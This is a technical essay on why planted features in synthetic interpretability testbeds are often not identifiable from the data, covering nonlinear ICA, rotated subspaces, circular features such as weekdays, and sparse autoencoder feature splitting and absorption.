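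How badly this scrambles the factors depends on $\alpha$. For $\alpha(r) = 1.5\,r^2$ radians, $u_1$ has a correlation of $-0.08$ with $z_1$ and $-0.06$ with $z_2$. The activation MCC is 0.08, and the best linear readout of $z_1$ from $u$ explains 1% of the variance in $z_1$. No information is lost, because rotating each circle back by $\alpha(r)$ recovers the factors. If the rotation were constant, which is the ambiguity that Gaussian sources already have in linear ICA, a linear probe could read both factors perfectly.

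The trick also works when the planted factors are not Gaussian. Gresele and colleagues describe the general method for constant rotations, which is to stretch each factor until it is Gaussian, rotate, and then undo the stretching. The same steps work with a swirl in place of the constant rotation.

Sparsity does not make the features unique either. Suppose two features fire independently, each is exactly zero when it does not fire, and their strengths vary continuously. If we replace each strength by its percentile, the inputs on which both features fire are spread evenly over a unit square. We can then rotate the points around the center of the square by an angle that shrinks smoothly to zero before the edges. The new pair of features has the same distribution as the old one, and the same features are active on every input, so L0 is unchanged. Because points near the edges stay fixed, the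 map joins smoothly to the inputs on which only one feature fires. The uniqueness theorems of dictionary learning rule out this alternative only because they require the data to be a weighted sum of the features.

### The impossibility theorem and its experiment

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) turned this kind of example into a general theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled, in their usage, if changing one planted factor changes only one learned factor. Let $z$ have at least two independent factors with a joint density. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, while

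$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j$$

Every factor in $f(z)$ depends on every factor in $z$. Since $z$ and $f(z)$ can generate identical data, a representation that is disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other, and a method given only the data cannot determine which was planted. The theorem covers independent factors, but Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) prove in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that a model remains unidentifiable with any fixed distribution over the factors.

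At the time, many researchers were trying to do what the theorem rules out in general. They usually used a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that encodes each input as a probability distribution over a short list of numbers and rebuilds the input from a sample of that distribution. Locatello and colleagues tested six methods that add a penalty to the VAE's loss, mostly to make the numbers independent of one another. They ran each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds, on seven image datasets with known factors. They scored the resulting models, more than 12,000 in all, with six measures of disentanglement.

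The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A bad setting often outscored a good one when it had a luckier seed. Locatello and colleagues chose the best-scoring setting on one seed and compared it with a randomly chosen model. On a new seed with the same dataset and measure, the chosen setting did at least as well as the random model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the measure also changed.

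The theorem does not imply these numbers. Seeds could disagree because several solutions are equally good, or because some training runs stopped at worse ones. If some runs were worse, we would expect them to differ noticeably in training loss or reconstruction error, but Locatello and colleagues found no clear relation between such quantities and disentanglement. That fits the first explanation better, though they did not check it directly by computing the loss of the planted factors.

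### What restores identifiability

Khemakhem and colleagues add a second observed variable $u$, such as a class label or the time segment a sample came from. The factors must be independent once $u$ is given, and $u$ must change their distributions. Formally,

$$p(z \mid u) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(u)} \exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\Big)$$

where the functions $T_{ij}$ describe which aspects of a factor's distribution can change, the parameters $\lambda_{ij}(u)$ set them for each value of $u$, and $Z_i(u)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For a Gaussian with mean zero and changing variance, $k = 1$ and $T_{i1}(z_i) = z_i^2$.

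The decisive assumption is a variability condition. There must be $nk+1$ values of $u$ for which the matrix

$$L = \big(\lambda(u_1)-\lambda(u_0),\ \dots,\ \lambda(u_{nk})-\lambda(u_0)\big)$$

is invertible. Two Gaussian factors with changing variances therefore need three settings. Variances of (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4) will do. In the first setting the swirl still goes undetected, but in the other two the cloud of points is an ellipse, and swirling it makes the components dependent. If the two variances always rose and fell together, the cloud would be circular in every setting, $L$ would be singular, and the swirl would survive.

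On its own, the condition guarantees only that the learned and planted versions of $T(z)$, not the factors themselves, agree up to an invertible matrix and a shift. With some smoothness, and either two or more changing aspects per factor or a single $T$ that is not monotonic, such as the square, the matrix reduces to a reordering. Each learned factor is then a function of one planted factor, though its scale may be distorted. This stronger result does not hold if the factors are Gaussian and $u$ shifts only their means. Rotating the factors and their means together then leaves the data unchanged, so the mixing matrix remains unknown however many settings there are.

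In simulations with five factors, 40 segments and 1,000 samples per segment, their method reached an activation MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two variants without access to $u$ did badly. The theory allows no more factors than data dimensions, which excludes superposition. The published paper also claimed to cover discrete data, but a later correction withdrew that claim because of an error in the proof.

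The later paper *ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) recovers single factors without requiring them to be independent. The factors can depend on one another in any fixed way, provided that $u$ acts on each of them separately. This setting is closer to testbeds with correlated features. With more learned features than data dimensions, the paper guarantees only that two models fitted to the same data agree up to a linear map.

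Time can play the role of $u$. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) use either the time index or the recent history of the data. They train a classifier to distinguish real pairs of data and history from pairs with the history shuffled. If one factor drifts slowly and another changes quickly, swirling them typically makes each component's future depend on the other's past, so the swirl can be detected. The guarantee depends on the kind of temporal structure. For changes between segments, Hyvärinen and Morioka's original 2016 result gives recovery up to a linear map, according to *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022). Methods that use each factor's correlation with its own past can recover individual factors. These methods don't help with the standard generator,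 which draws each vector independently.

Sparse mechanisms are useful when an experimenter can intervene and each intervention affects only a few factors. The method looks for the explanation in which interventions affect as few factors as possible. Sébastien Lachapelle and colleagues proved in 2022 that this can recover individual factors if, for each factor, the interventions that affect it have no other factor in common. Garfinkle and Hillar's condition on which features fire together has the same form. Two factors that interventions always change together stay in one block. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, call such block-level recovery weaker but often more realistic.

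Training on several views of the same thing also tends to recover factors in blocks. Two photographs of an object might share its shape and colour but differ in lighting. A network trained to give both photographs the same representation, while keeping as much information as it can, may recover the shared factors as a group, but nothing in its training separates shape from colour. Even recovering the group depends on the requirement to keep information. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) examines an objective that only requires paired representations to agree and their coordinates to be uncorrelated with equal variance. If each view fully determines the underlying state, every function of the state that meets the condition on coordinates is optimal, so two perfectly trained networks can learn completely uncorrelated representations.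 With 60 states and eight learned dimensions, the set of optimal solutions has 436 dimensions, whereas rotations of a single solution account for 28.

One can restrict the mixing function instead of adding observations. The textbook treats the case where the factors are mixed linearly and a separate invertible function then distorts each observed coordinate. Under weak conditions, the factors are again identifiable up to order and scale. A single network layer has this form if its nonlinearity is invertible, but the common ReLU is not invertible because it sets all negative values to zero.

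### Factors inside a trained classifier

Testbeds with a trained network usually have labels, and the labels help shape the hidden layer. Zhou and Klindt (2026) work out how far this goes in *Complete or Sparse*. They assume that the true label probabilities depend on the factors through a linear map $W^*$ followed by a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Let $n'$ be the rank of $W^*$, roughly the number of independent combinations of factors that matter for the labels. If the hidden layer has at least $n'$ dimensions, every optimal network has the form

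$$h(z) = Az + \nu(z)$$

where $\nu(z)$ is a part that the final readout ignores. The part that affects the labels is linear in the factors, even if the raw inputs were a complicated function of them. This is an affine guarantee, and only for what the labels depend on. If the layer is narrower than $n'$, the best encoding is generically nonlinear. In their simulations with $n' = 8$, nonlinear encoders fitted the labels better than linear ones at widths of 2, 4 and 6, and the advantage vanished at 8.

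Recovering single factors requires more assumptions. One set of assumptions is that the layer has exactly as many neurons as there are factors, that the factors follow exponential distributions given the label, and that activations are non-negative and as small as possible on average. Each neuron then encodes one factor. The other set is closer to superposition. There may be more factors than $n'$, but few are active at once, and the labels depend on them through a matrix that satisfies the spark condition. The matrix $A$ then satisfies the condition too, so the hidden vector determines the activations once $A$ is known. An SAE still has to learn $A$, so the requirements on how varied the activations are apply again.

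The result for narrow layers assumes that the factors have a positive density throughout some region. Features that are usually exactly zero do not meet this assumption, so the result does not settle whether a network that represents many sparse features in a narrow layer must encode them nonlinearly.

The ignored part $\nu(z)$ creates a separate problem for scoring. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which any extra quantity can be appended to a network's representation without changing its predictions, as long as the readout ignores it. Good task performance therefore cannot show whether the hidden layer contains a planted factor that is irrelevant to the labels. If training has discarded the factor, no SAE can recover it, and a low score reflects the network rather than the SAE.

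Agreement between runs does not show that they have recovered the planted factors either. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes agreement between solutions from agreement with the true factors. It proves that internal representations are nearly unique up to rigid transformations, such as rotations, under conditions on how later layers stretch or compress distances. Two networks can satisfy this result while both are rotated relative to the planted factors. If the encoding is curved, an SAE approximates it with flat patches, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) illustrates, so several latents may each cover part of one factor's range.

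### What a testbed may ask for

Whoever builds a generator knows the factors, but the data do not contain that knowledge. A method can fairly be judged only on what the data and its stated assumptions determine. If samples are independent, the mixing function is unrestricted, and there are no labels, views or interventions, returning the swirled Gaussian pair is not an error. If only the means of Gaussian factors change between settings, it is fair to require recovery of the factors up to an affine map, but not one learned factor per planted factor. If the variances change suitably, it is fair to require one learned factor per planted factor.

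Even the list of factors can be partly a matter of choice. Joshi and colleagues describe a circuit in which temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage. A generator might plant all four quantities, though only two can vary freely. A method that recovered just temperature and current would keep all the information. Whether it should also list voltage depends on how the list will be used.

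### Success through a good inductive bias

Methods do sometimes recover planted factors without such guarantees, as Locatello and colleagues accept. Their theorem concerns arbitrary generators, and they conclude that success requires an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a method prefer one solution among several that fit equally well. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally converge to the true factors instead of a scrambled version.

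Two generators can plant different features and still produce exactly the same data. The first plants the Gaussian pair $z$ and outputs $x = z$. The second plants the swirled pair $u$ and outputs $x$ by undoing the swirl. Because the data are the same, a deterministic method with the same seed must return the same answer for both. If it returns $z$, its activation MCC is 1 on the first testbed and 0.08 on the second. The perfect score could not have come from the data alone. It shows that the method's inductive bias matches the first generator's mixing function.

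That can still be valuable. Few people would think the second generator a plausible model of a neural network, and Zhou and Klindt's theorem gives some reason to expect simple encodings in wide enough classifiers. If real networks mix their factors simply, a method biased toward simple mixing will tend to do well on them. But the testbed is built on the assumption that they do, so it can't test it. An experimenter can measure how widely the bias helps by keeping the factors fixed and varying the architecture, depth and training of the network that mixes them. The 54.9% that Locatello and colleagues found when they transferred settings across datasets and measures is a reason not to assume that it helps widely.

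Stating the preference as an assumption also helps. Gresele and colleagues propose that each factor should influence the data in its own direction, so that the vectors $\partial g/\partial z_i$ are perpendicular to one another at every point. They prove that this excludes a large class of the known rivals, but they do not prove uniqueness in general. In the example of the two generators, $x = z$ meets the condition everywhere, while the swirled description violates it almost everywhere. A testbed that adopts the condition may therefore count the swirled description as an error, but it must still accept a constant rotation of the Gaussian pair, which also meets the condition.

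## What if planted features share a subspace that can be rotated?

Rotating two Gaussian factors by a constant angle can't be detected from the data. Rotations also matter for non-Gaussian data, because some features may need a plane or a larger subspace rather than a single direction. An experimenter who plants such a feature has to choose axes for it, and a score that compares directions will count those axes as the correct answer.

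### Features with more than one dimension

The best-known example is the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days as points around a circle in calendar order, and represent the months the same way. A circle lies in a plane, so such a feature has a plane instead of a direction and two activations instead of one.

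Any two features span a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for when a plane holds a single feature. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that meet one of two conditions. The parts may be statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be. Or their distribution may be a mixture,

$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$$

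where $\delta(b)$ fixes $b$ at zero on a fraction $w$ of the inputs, and the two terms cover separate regions. A code with one direction for each breed of dog is a mixture. Points spread evenly around a circle meet neither condition, whichever way we turn the axes, so the circle is irreducible.

Real data never fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how closely they fit. They grouped the latents of GPT-2 SAEs into 1,000 clusters and scored each cluster on both conditions. The clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th as candidates for irreducible features.

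Mistral 7B also seems to compute with its circle. It answers 31 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" correctly, and moving its internal state to another day's position on the circle changes the answer to match. GPT-2 has the circle too but gets only 8 of the 49 right, about what guessing would give, so even a clean circle is weak evidence that a network uses it.

### Finding the subspace without the axes

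Independent subspace analysis extends ICA to this situation by assuming that the sources come in groups that are independent of each other, though sources within a group may be dependent. In *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz first rescale the data and the sources so that all coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one. The data then determine the sources up to the order of the groups and an orthogonal transformation (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) inside each group, so the answer is a block in the terms used earlier.

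The groups must also be irreducible, meaning that none can be split into independent parts. Otherwise, a group of four that contained two independent pairs could be listed as either one group or two. Theis (2006) introduced irreducible groups for this reason in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, and *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* sketches a proof that the decomposition into them is unique. Irreducibility corresponds to the first of the two conditions of Engels and colleagues.

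Szabó and colleagues also prove that, for some kinds of sources, one can run ordinary ICA and then sort its components into groups. The theorem covers groups whose distribution is unchanged by rotation. For such a group, every choice of axes does equally well on the ICA objective, but the algorithm still returns one set of directions, with no indication that the choice is arbitrary.

These results assume an invertible mixing matrix, so they do not cover superposition.

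### How far a rotation lowers the score

Suppose a generator plants a feature on two perpendicular axes, and a method recovers the plane exactly but returns axes rotated by 45 degrees. Each learned direction has an absolute cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$ with each planted one, so the direction MCC is 0.71. For a random rotation angle, the MCC is 0.90 on average.

Scores can be much lower in larger subspaces. A Hadamard matrix is a square array of $+1$s and $-1$s whose rows are perpendicular to one another. Dividing a 16-by-16 Hadamard matrix by 4 gives its rows length one, which makes the matrix orthogonal. If the learned directions are 16 perpendicular planted axes transformed by this matrix, each has an absolute cosine of 0.25 with every planted axis. Every pairing then scores 0.25, even though the subspace was recovered perfectly.

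Any other set of $m$ perpendicular axes in the same subspace scores at least $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the worst cases are 0.71 for 2 dimensions and 0.25 for 16. The squared cosines between the planted axes and the other set form a table whose rows and columns each sum to 1. By Birkhoff's theorem, such a table is a weighted average of one-to-one pairings. The best pairing scores at least as high as the weighted average of all the pairings' scores, and that average is lowest, at $1/\sqrt{m}$, when all the cosines are equal in magnitude.

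A fairer comparison uses the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first, $\theta_1$, is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the pair that gave the first, and so on. If $u_1, \dots, u_m$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the planted subspace, and $v_1, \dots, v_m$ do the same for the learned one, a subspace overlap score is

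$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos^2\theta_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(u_i^\top v_j)^2$$

For the 45-degree rotation, the four squared cosines are each $1/2$, and the overlap is $2/2 = 1$. For the Hadamard rotation, the 256 squared cosines are each $1/16$, and the overlap is $16/16 = 1$. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would have an overlap of about 0.02.

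*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) likewise treats a $k$-dimensional feature as a subspace rather than a list of $k$ directions. But the score needs a rule for choosing which latents to include, because a large SAE dictionary usually spans the whole space and so contains every planted subspace, whatever the SAE has learned. The score also ignores the axes even when the data determine them.

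### When the rotation is a real freedom

Let $z$ be the vector of activations within a group. The choice of perpendicular axes is arbitrary if $Rz$ has the same distribution as $z$ for every rotation $R$. This holds when the direction of $z$ is uniformly distributed and independent of its length. The average L0, the average L1 and any other quantity that depends only on the distribution of $z$ are then the same for every choice of axes. The group can be inactive on most inputs, because rotation leaves a zero vector unchanged. If the criteria also concern how the group relates to other features, the symmetry has to hold for every combination of values those features take.

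As in linear ICA, independent activations have rotational symmetry only if they are Gaussian. If they are sparse and independent, a method that returns rotated axes is wrong.

Two sparse features are enough to show this. Let the features have perpendicular unit directions $a$ and $b$, and let each fire independently on 10% of inputs with strength 1. The alternative axes are $u = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (a-b)/\sqrt{2}$.

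| Input | Share of inputs | L0, planted | L0, rotated | L1, planted | L1, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature fires | 18% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Both fire | 1% | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average over all inputs | 100% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The rotated axes give a sparser representation only when both features fire, which is rare. They also need an activation of $-1/\sqrt{2}$ on $v$ whenever $b$ fires alone, so an SAE with non-negative activations would need a third latent for $-v$. The planted axes have lower L0 when each feature fires on less than two thirds of inputs, and lower L1 when each fires on less than about 59%. Above the corresponding threshold, the rotated axes have the lower value.

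A direction MCC of 0.71 on such sparse data therefore reflects a real error, even though the subspace overlap is still 1. The same applies to *SynthSAEBench*, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plant only one-dimensional features with non-negative activations. Because the activations are never negative, rotating them changes their distribution. The hierarchies in *SynthSAEBench* do allow alternatives to some of its features, but not arbitrary rotations.

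A sparsity penalty fixes the axes only when the data have a preferred direction. Yao and colleagues write that a penalty on each latent's activation limits the ways latents can be mixed to reordering and changes of sign. This holds for a single input, where rotating the activations usually changes their L1 norm. But training minimises the average over all inputs, and if rotation leaves the data distribution unchanged, it leaves the average L1 norm unchanged too.

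### Covering a circle with non-negative latents

Most SAEs allow only non-negative activations, so two latents cannot represent a whole circle. Using the circle's two axes takes four latents, one for the positive side and one for the negative side of each axis. Three latents in evenly spaced directions would also be enough, and there is no upper limit on how many could be used.

Take $n \geq 3$ evenly spaced directions and points spread evenly around a circle of radius one. An ideal encoder can rebuild each point exactly from the two nearest directions. The average L1 is then

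$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

whatever the angle of the first direction.

| Latents | Average L0 | Average L1 | Lowest direction MCC with two planted axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.27 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.05 | 0.92 |
| 24 | 2 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

All three dictionaries reconstruct the circle perfectly and have the same L0. L1 falls as latents are added, by smaller and smaller amounts, but does not depend on their placement. The last column rises because a denser set of directions is bound to include some close to the planted axes, wherever the experimenter put them.

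Engels and colleagues expect SAEs to use many latents for a two-dimensional feature for a related reason. If only two latents span the plane, both must usually be active, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) observed this directly in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, where a feature manifold is a curved set of points, such as a circle, that a feature's activations trace out. When they trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on a circle, the loss kept falling as they added latents, and each latent covered a shorter arc. The loss could keep falling until there were dozens of latents on the circle.

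Those latents might otherwise have gone to rarer features. To study the trade-off, Michaud and colleagues suppose that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that giving it $n_i$ latents leaves a loss proportional to $n_i^{-\beta}$. In the best allocation, one more latent would reduce the total loss by the same amount wherever it went, which gives

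$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to the number of latents, $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, common manifolds take most of the latents, and the number of features discovered grows only as $N^{1/\gamma}$. A single manifold can cause this. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features. Such an SAE could still have a high direction MCC if the planted list were short enough.

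It is not yet known whether real SAEs behave this way. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05, which is low enough to cause problems. But when the distance from the centre also varied, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each side of each axis. This is probably because a latent needs a threshold to fire on a short arc, and a threshold that suits one radius is wrong for another. The radius does vary in language models. Engels and colleagues describe the weekday feature as a cone, in which the feature's strength sets the size of the circle. For a plane, this variation would settle the number of latents at about four but leave their orientation free.

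The evidence on $\alpha$ is also weaker than it looks. In SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2, latent firing rates scale as rank to the power $-0.57$ or $-0.74$. Michaud and colleagues suggest that $\alpha$ could therefore be 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the exponent is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these values would make $\alpha$ negative and rule out the harmful case. They also warn that latent firing rates may not match feature frequencies.

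SAEs behave less neatly when several manifolds are added together. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) planted 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. They tested whether each manifold could be rebuilt from only as many latents as its subspace has dimensions, which avoids comparing axes. TopK SAEs did best when about four latents were active per input. With fewer, the SAE split each manifold among unrelated latents, and with more, it used many redundant ones. On the language model Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs needed far more latents than the subspaces had dimensions.

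Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this freedom helps explain why SAEs trained from different starting points learn different dictionaries, since several sets of latents can cover the same manifold equally well. The explanation applies only to latents that cover manifolds, so it would not account for disagreement about features with a single direction.

### Circles made of one-dimensional features

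A circle in a network's activations can come from several separate features rather than one two-dimensional feature. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on lists recording which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. Each word is a separate planted feature, either present or absent. The network had to compress each list into a layer of 1,000 dimensions. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle when plotted along their two main axes of variation.

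The circle reflects which words occur together. January appears with February and December more often than with August, so the network can save capacity by giving neighbouring months similar directions. "December" then also helps to reconstruct "Christmas". The circle disappears when the layer has more dimensions. In a smaller experiment with twelve features whose correlations formed a cycle, the network arranged them in a circle when the layer had fewer than six dimensions and made them perpendicular when it had twelve.

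The correct answer for this generator is twelve directions, and a method that returned only the plane would lose most of the information. A linear readout recovered the months from the layer with an $R^2$ of 0.98, which would be impossible if their directions lay in a plane. A testbed that measured only overlap with the circle's plane would give a perfect score to a method that merged the twelve features into two dimensions.

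Prieto and colleagues distinguish these presence-coding features from value-coding ones, which encode a quantity such as an angle or a coordinate. They trained a second network to judge the relative positions of pairs of American cities. Its training data contained no correlations between cities, yet it arranged them like a map. Keeping only the two coordinates preserved 93% accuracy, while removing them reduced it to 22%. The researchers propose checking whether a shape matches the way features occur together, in which case it probably comes from compression. But days and months in ordinary text occur together in cycles and are also useful for calculation, so this check may not identify the source of a shape in a language model.

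More recent evidence makes even the weekday circle look less like a rotatable plane. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved Llama 3.1 8B's representation of a day steadily around the circle at an early layer. The model's output stayed nearly constant close to each day and changed quickly in between. They also took thousands of passages ending in a day, swapped in each of the other six days, and subtracted the average effect of each passage. The resulting representations formed seven separate clusters.

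Engels and colleagues reported that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift the representation towards the previous day, which suggested that days lie on a continuous circle. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts, but those for clock times were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, but moving it the same distance out of the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues note that days take only seven values, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

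If each day were exactly a ray from the centre, varying only in strength, the circle would be reducible. An axis along Monday's ray would have every Monday on it and no other day, which makes the feature a mixture by the definition of Engels and colleagues. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues would then apply within the plane, because only one day is active at a time and no two rays lie on the same line. Any dictionary of seven directions that rebuilt the data with one latent per input must therefore contain the seven rays. An experimenter who planted two axes for this data would have chosen the wrong basis, and would wrongly mark down an SAE that found the seven days.

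## Are feature splitting and absorption errors or other valid descriptions?

Whether the weekdays are one plane or seven directions depends partly on how finely we divide the data. The same issue arises when researchers train SAEs of different sizes on the same vectors, because larger dictionaries tend to cut broad categories into narrower ones. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues reported this in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) and called it feature splitting. In a small SAE, one latent fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three base64 latents, one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

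Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described a less tidy version in *A is for Absorption* (2024). One latent seemed to fire on words that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". A separate latent for "short" fired instead, and its direction contained part of the "starts with S" direction. They called this feature absorption because the narrow latent takes over the broad one's function on some inputs.

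To measure absorption, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict a word's first letter from the model's internal vector. They found the latents that best tracked each letter, then collected the words on which the probe was right but those latents were inactive. For each of these words, they estimated how much every active latent contributed to the model's answer to a spelling question. If one latent clearly contributed most and its direction partly aligned with the probe's, they counted the word as a case of absorption.

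A latent with such gaps detects S-words poorly, and anyone who trusts its apparent meaning will be misled. The dictionary may still describe the data correctly, depending on what else could have produced the same vectors. A planted example makes this easy to check.

### A parent and a child

Suppose a generator plants two perpendicular directions of length one, a parent $a$ (such as "dog") and a child $b$ (such as "golden retriever"). The parent fires on 20% of inputs. The child fires on 5% of inputs, and only when the parent does. Each has strength 1 whenever it fires.

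An SAE might learn the absorbed dictionary, which consists of $a$ and $c = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. It uses $a$ when the parent fires alone, and $c$, with activation $\sqrt{2}$, when both fire. It rebuilds every vector exactly.

| Input | Share of inputs | L0, planted | L0, absorbed | L1, planted | L1, absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fires | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent alone | 15% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
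| Both fire | 5% | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average | 100% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The absorbed dictionary is sparser on both measures, and no exact dictionary of unit-length directions can be sparser on either. It reconstructs each non-empty input with a single latent that points in the same direction as the input, as the merged latent does for two features that always fire together.

Yet it scores below 1 when measured against the planted basis. The direction $c$ has a cosine of 0.71 with $b$, so the direction MCC is 0.85. Of every 100 inputs, 20 contain the parent, and the latent for $a$ fires on only 15 of those, a recall of 0.75.

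A second generator plants $a$, which fires on 15% of inputs with strength 1, and $c$, which fires on a different 5% with strength $\sqrt{2}$. The two never fire together. For example, $a$ could be "ordinary dog" and $c$ "golden retriever", where retrievers happen to have a direction close to that of other dogs. This generator produces exactly the same vectors in the same proportions as the first, but scoring against its planted features reverses the marks.

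| Dictionary the SAE returns | Marks under the first generator | Marks under the second generator |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | MCC 1; latent $a$ has recall 1 and precision 1 | MCC 0.85; latent $a$ has recall 1 and precision 0.75 |
| $a$ and $c$ | MCC 0.85; latent $a$ has recall 0.75 and precision 1 | MCC 1; latent $a$ has recall 1 and precision 1 |

No method can do well under both generators, since it receives the same data from each. If the stated criteria are exact reconstruction and sparsity, the absorbed dictionary is an equivalent answer under the first generator and should not lose marks there. But the pair $a, b$ is not an equivalent answer under the second, because it is less sparse than the planted dictionary.

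Statistical independence, the criterion used in ICA, does not favor the parent and child either. Knowing whether the parent fires gives 0.124 bits of information about whether the child does, compared with 0.012 bits for the mutually exclusive pair, so the absorbed description is also closer to independent. Preferring $a$ and $b$ requires some other reason, such as wanting one latent for all dogs. The labels in the absorption measure of Chanin and colleagues encode this preference. If the label covers all the dogs, the measure's first step will show that the broad latent does not fire on a quarter of them, whichever generator made the data.

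Absorption becomes a real error if the first generator is changed slightly so that $b$ sometimes fires alone. To reconstruct $b$ alone, the absorbed dictionary would need a negative activation on $a$, so a non-negative SAE is left with a squared error of about 0.5 on each such input. The planted pair then fits the data better, but an L1 penalty may still favour the absorbed dictionary. With $\lambda = 0.1$ in the classic loss, the absorbed dictionary has the lower loss as long as $b$ fires alone on fewer than about 0.6% of inputs, so in that range the error comes from the objective.

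Feature splitting can leave even less of the parent. Suppose a parent $a$ has four children, each perpendicular to everything else, and exactly one child is active whenever the parent is, again at strength 1. The data then lie on four rays, along $a+b_1$ to $a+b_4$. Four latents reconstruct the data with one active per input, whereas the planted basis needs five directions and two active features per input. The direction MCC is 0.71, and the best single latent for the parent has a recall of 0.25. But the data do not determine $a$, because one could subtract any vector from the parent, add it to all four children, and get the same inputs. Failing to recover $a$ is therefore hardly an error by the SAE.

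### When the strengths vary

Constant strengths make the example unusually clean. Let the parent have strength $\alpha$ and the child strength $\beta$ instead. For any number $t$,

$$\alpha a + \beta b = (\alpha - t\beta)\,a + \beta\,(b + ta)$$

This is Peng and colleagues' parent-and-child identity with $t$ in place of their $-\lambda$, so the child's direction is fixed only up to adding a multiple of the parent's. A positive $t$ is possible as long as $\alpha - t\beta$ never drops below zero, so the largest possible $t$ is the smallest ratio $\alpha/\beta$ that occurs.

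L0 is the same for all these versions, except on inputs where $\alpha$ equals $t\beta$ exactly. (With constant strengths and $t = 1$ that happens every time, which is why the parent's latent fell silent.) L1 differs. Once the child's direction has length one again, the total activation on an input where both fire is

$$\alpha + \beta\left(\sqrt{1+t^2} - t\right)$$

The bracket equals 1 at $t=0$ and shrinks steadily as $t$ grows, so L1 favours the largest $t$ that the data allow.

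How large that is depends on the weakest parents. Let $\alpha$ range evenly from 1 to 2 and $\beta$ from 0 to 1. The ratio never falls below 1, so $t$ can reach 1. The average L1 when both fire falls from 2.00 to 1.71, and the direction MCC is 0.85, as before. The parent's latent now fires whenever the parent does, so its recall is 1, but it fires more weakly when the child is present. A test that looks only for latents that fail to fire would miss this kind of absorption.

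If both strengths are instead independent and uniform between 0 and 1, some parents are arbitrarily weak next to their children, so every positive $t$ causes some error. The error grows only as $t^3$, while the reduction in L1 grows in proportion to $t$. For a small penalty, the best compromise is roughly $t = \sqrt{2\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the child's direction tilts by about 8 degrees, which barely lowers direction MCC. Two generators with the same hierarchy can therefore lead to very different scores, depending on whether parents are ever weak next to their children.

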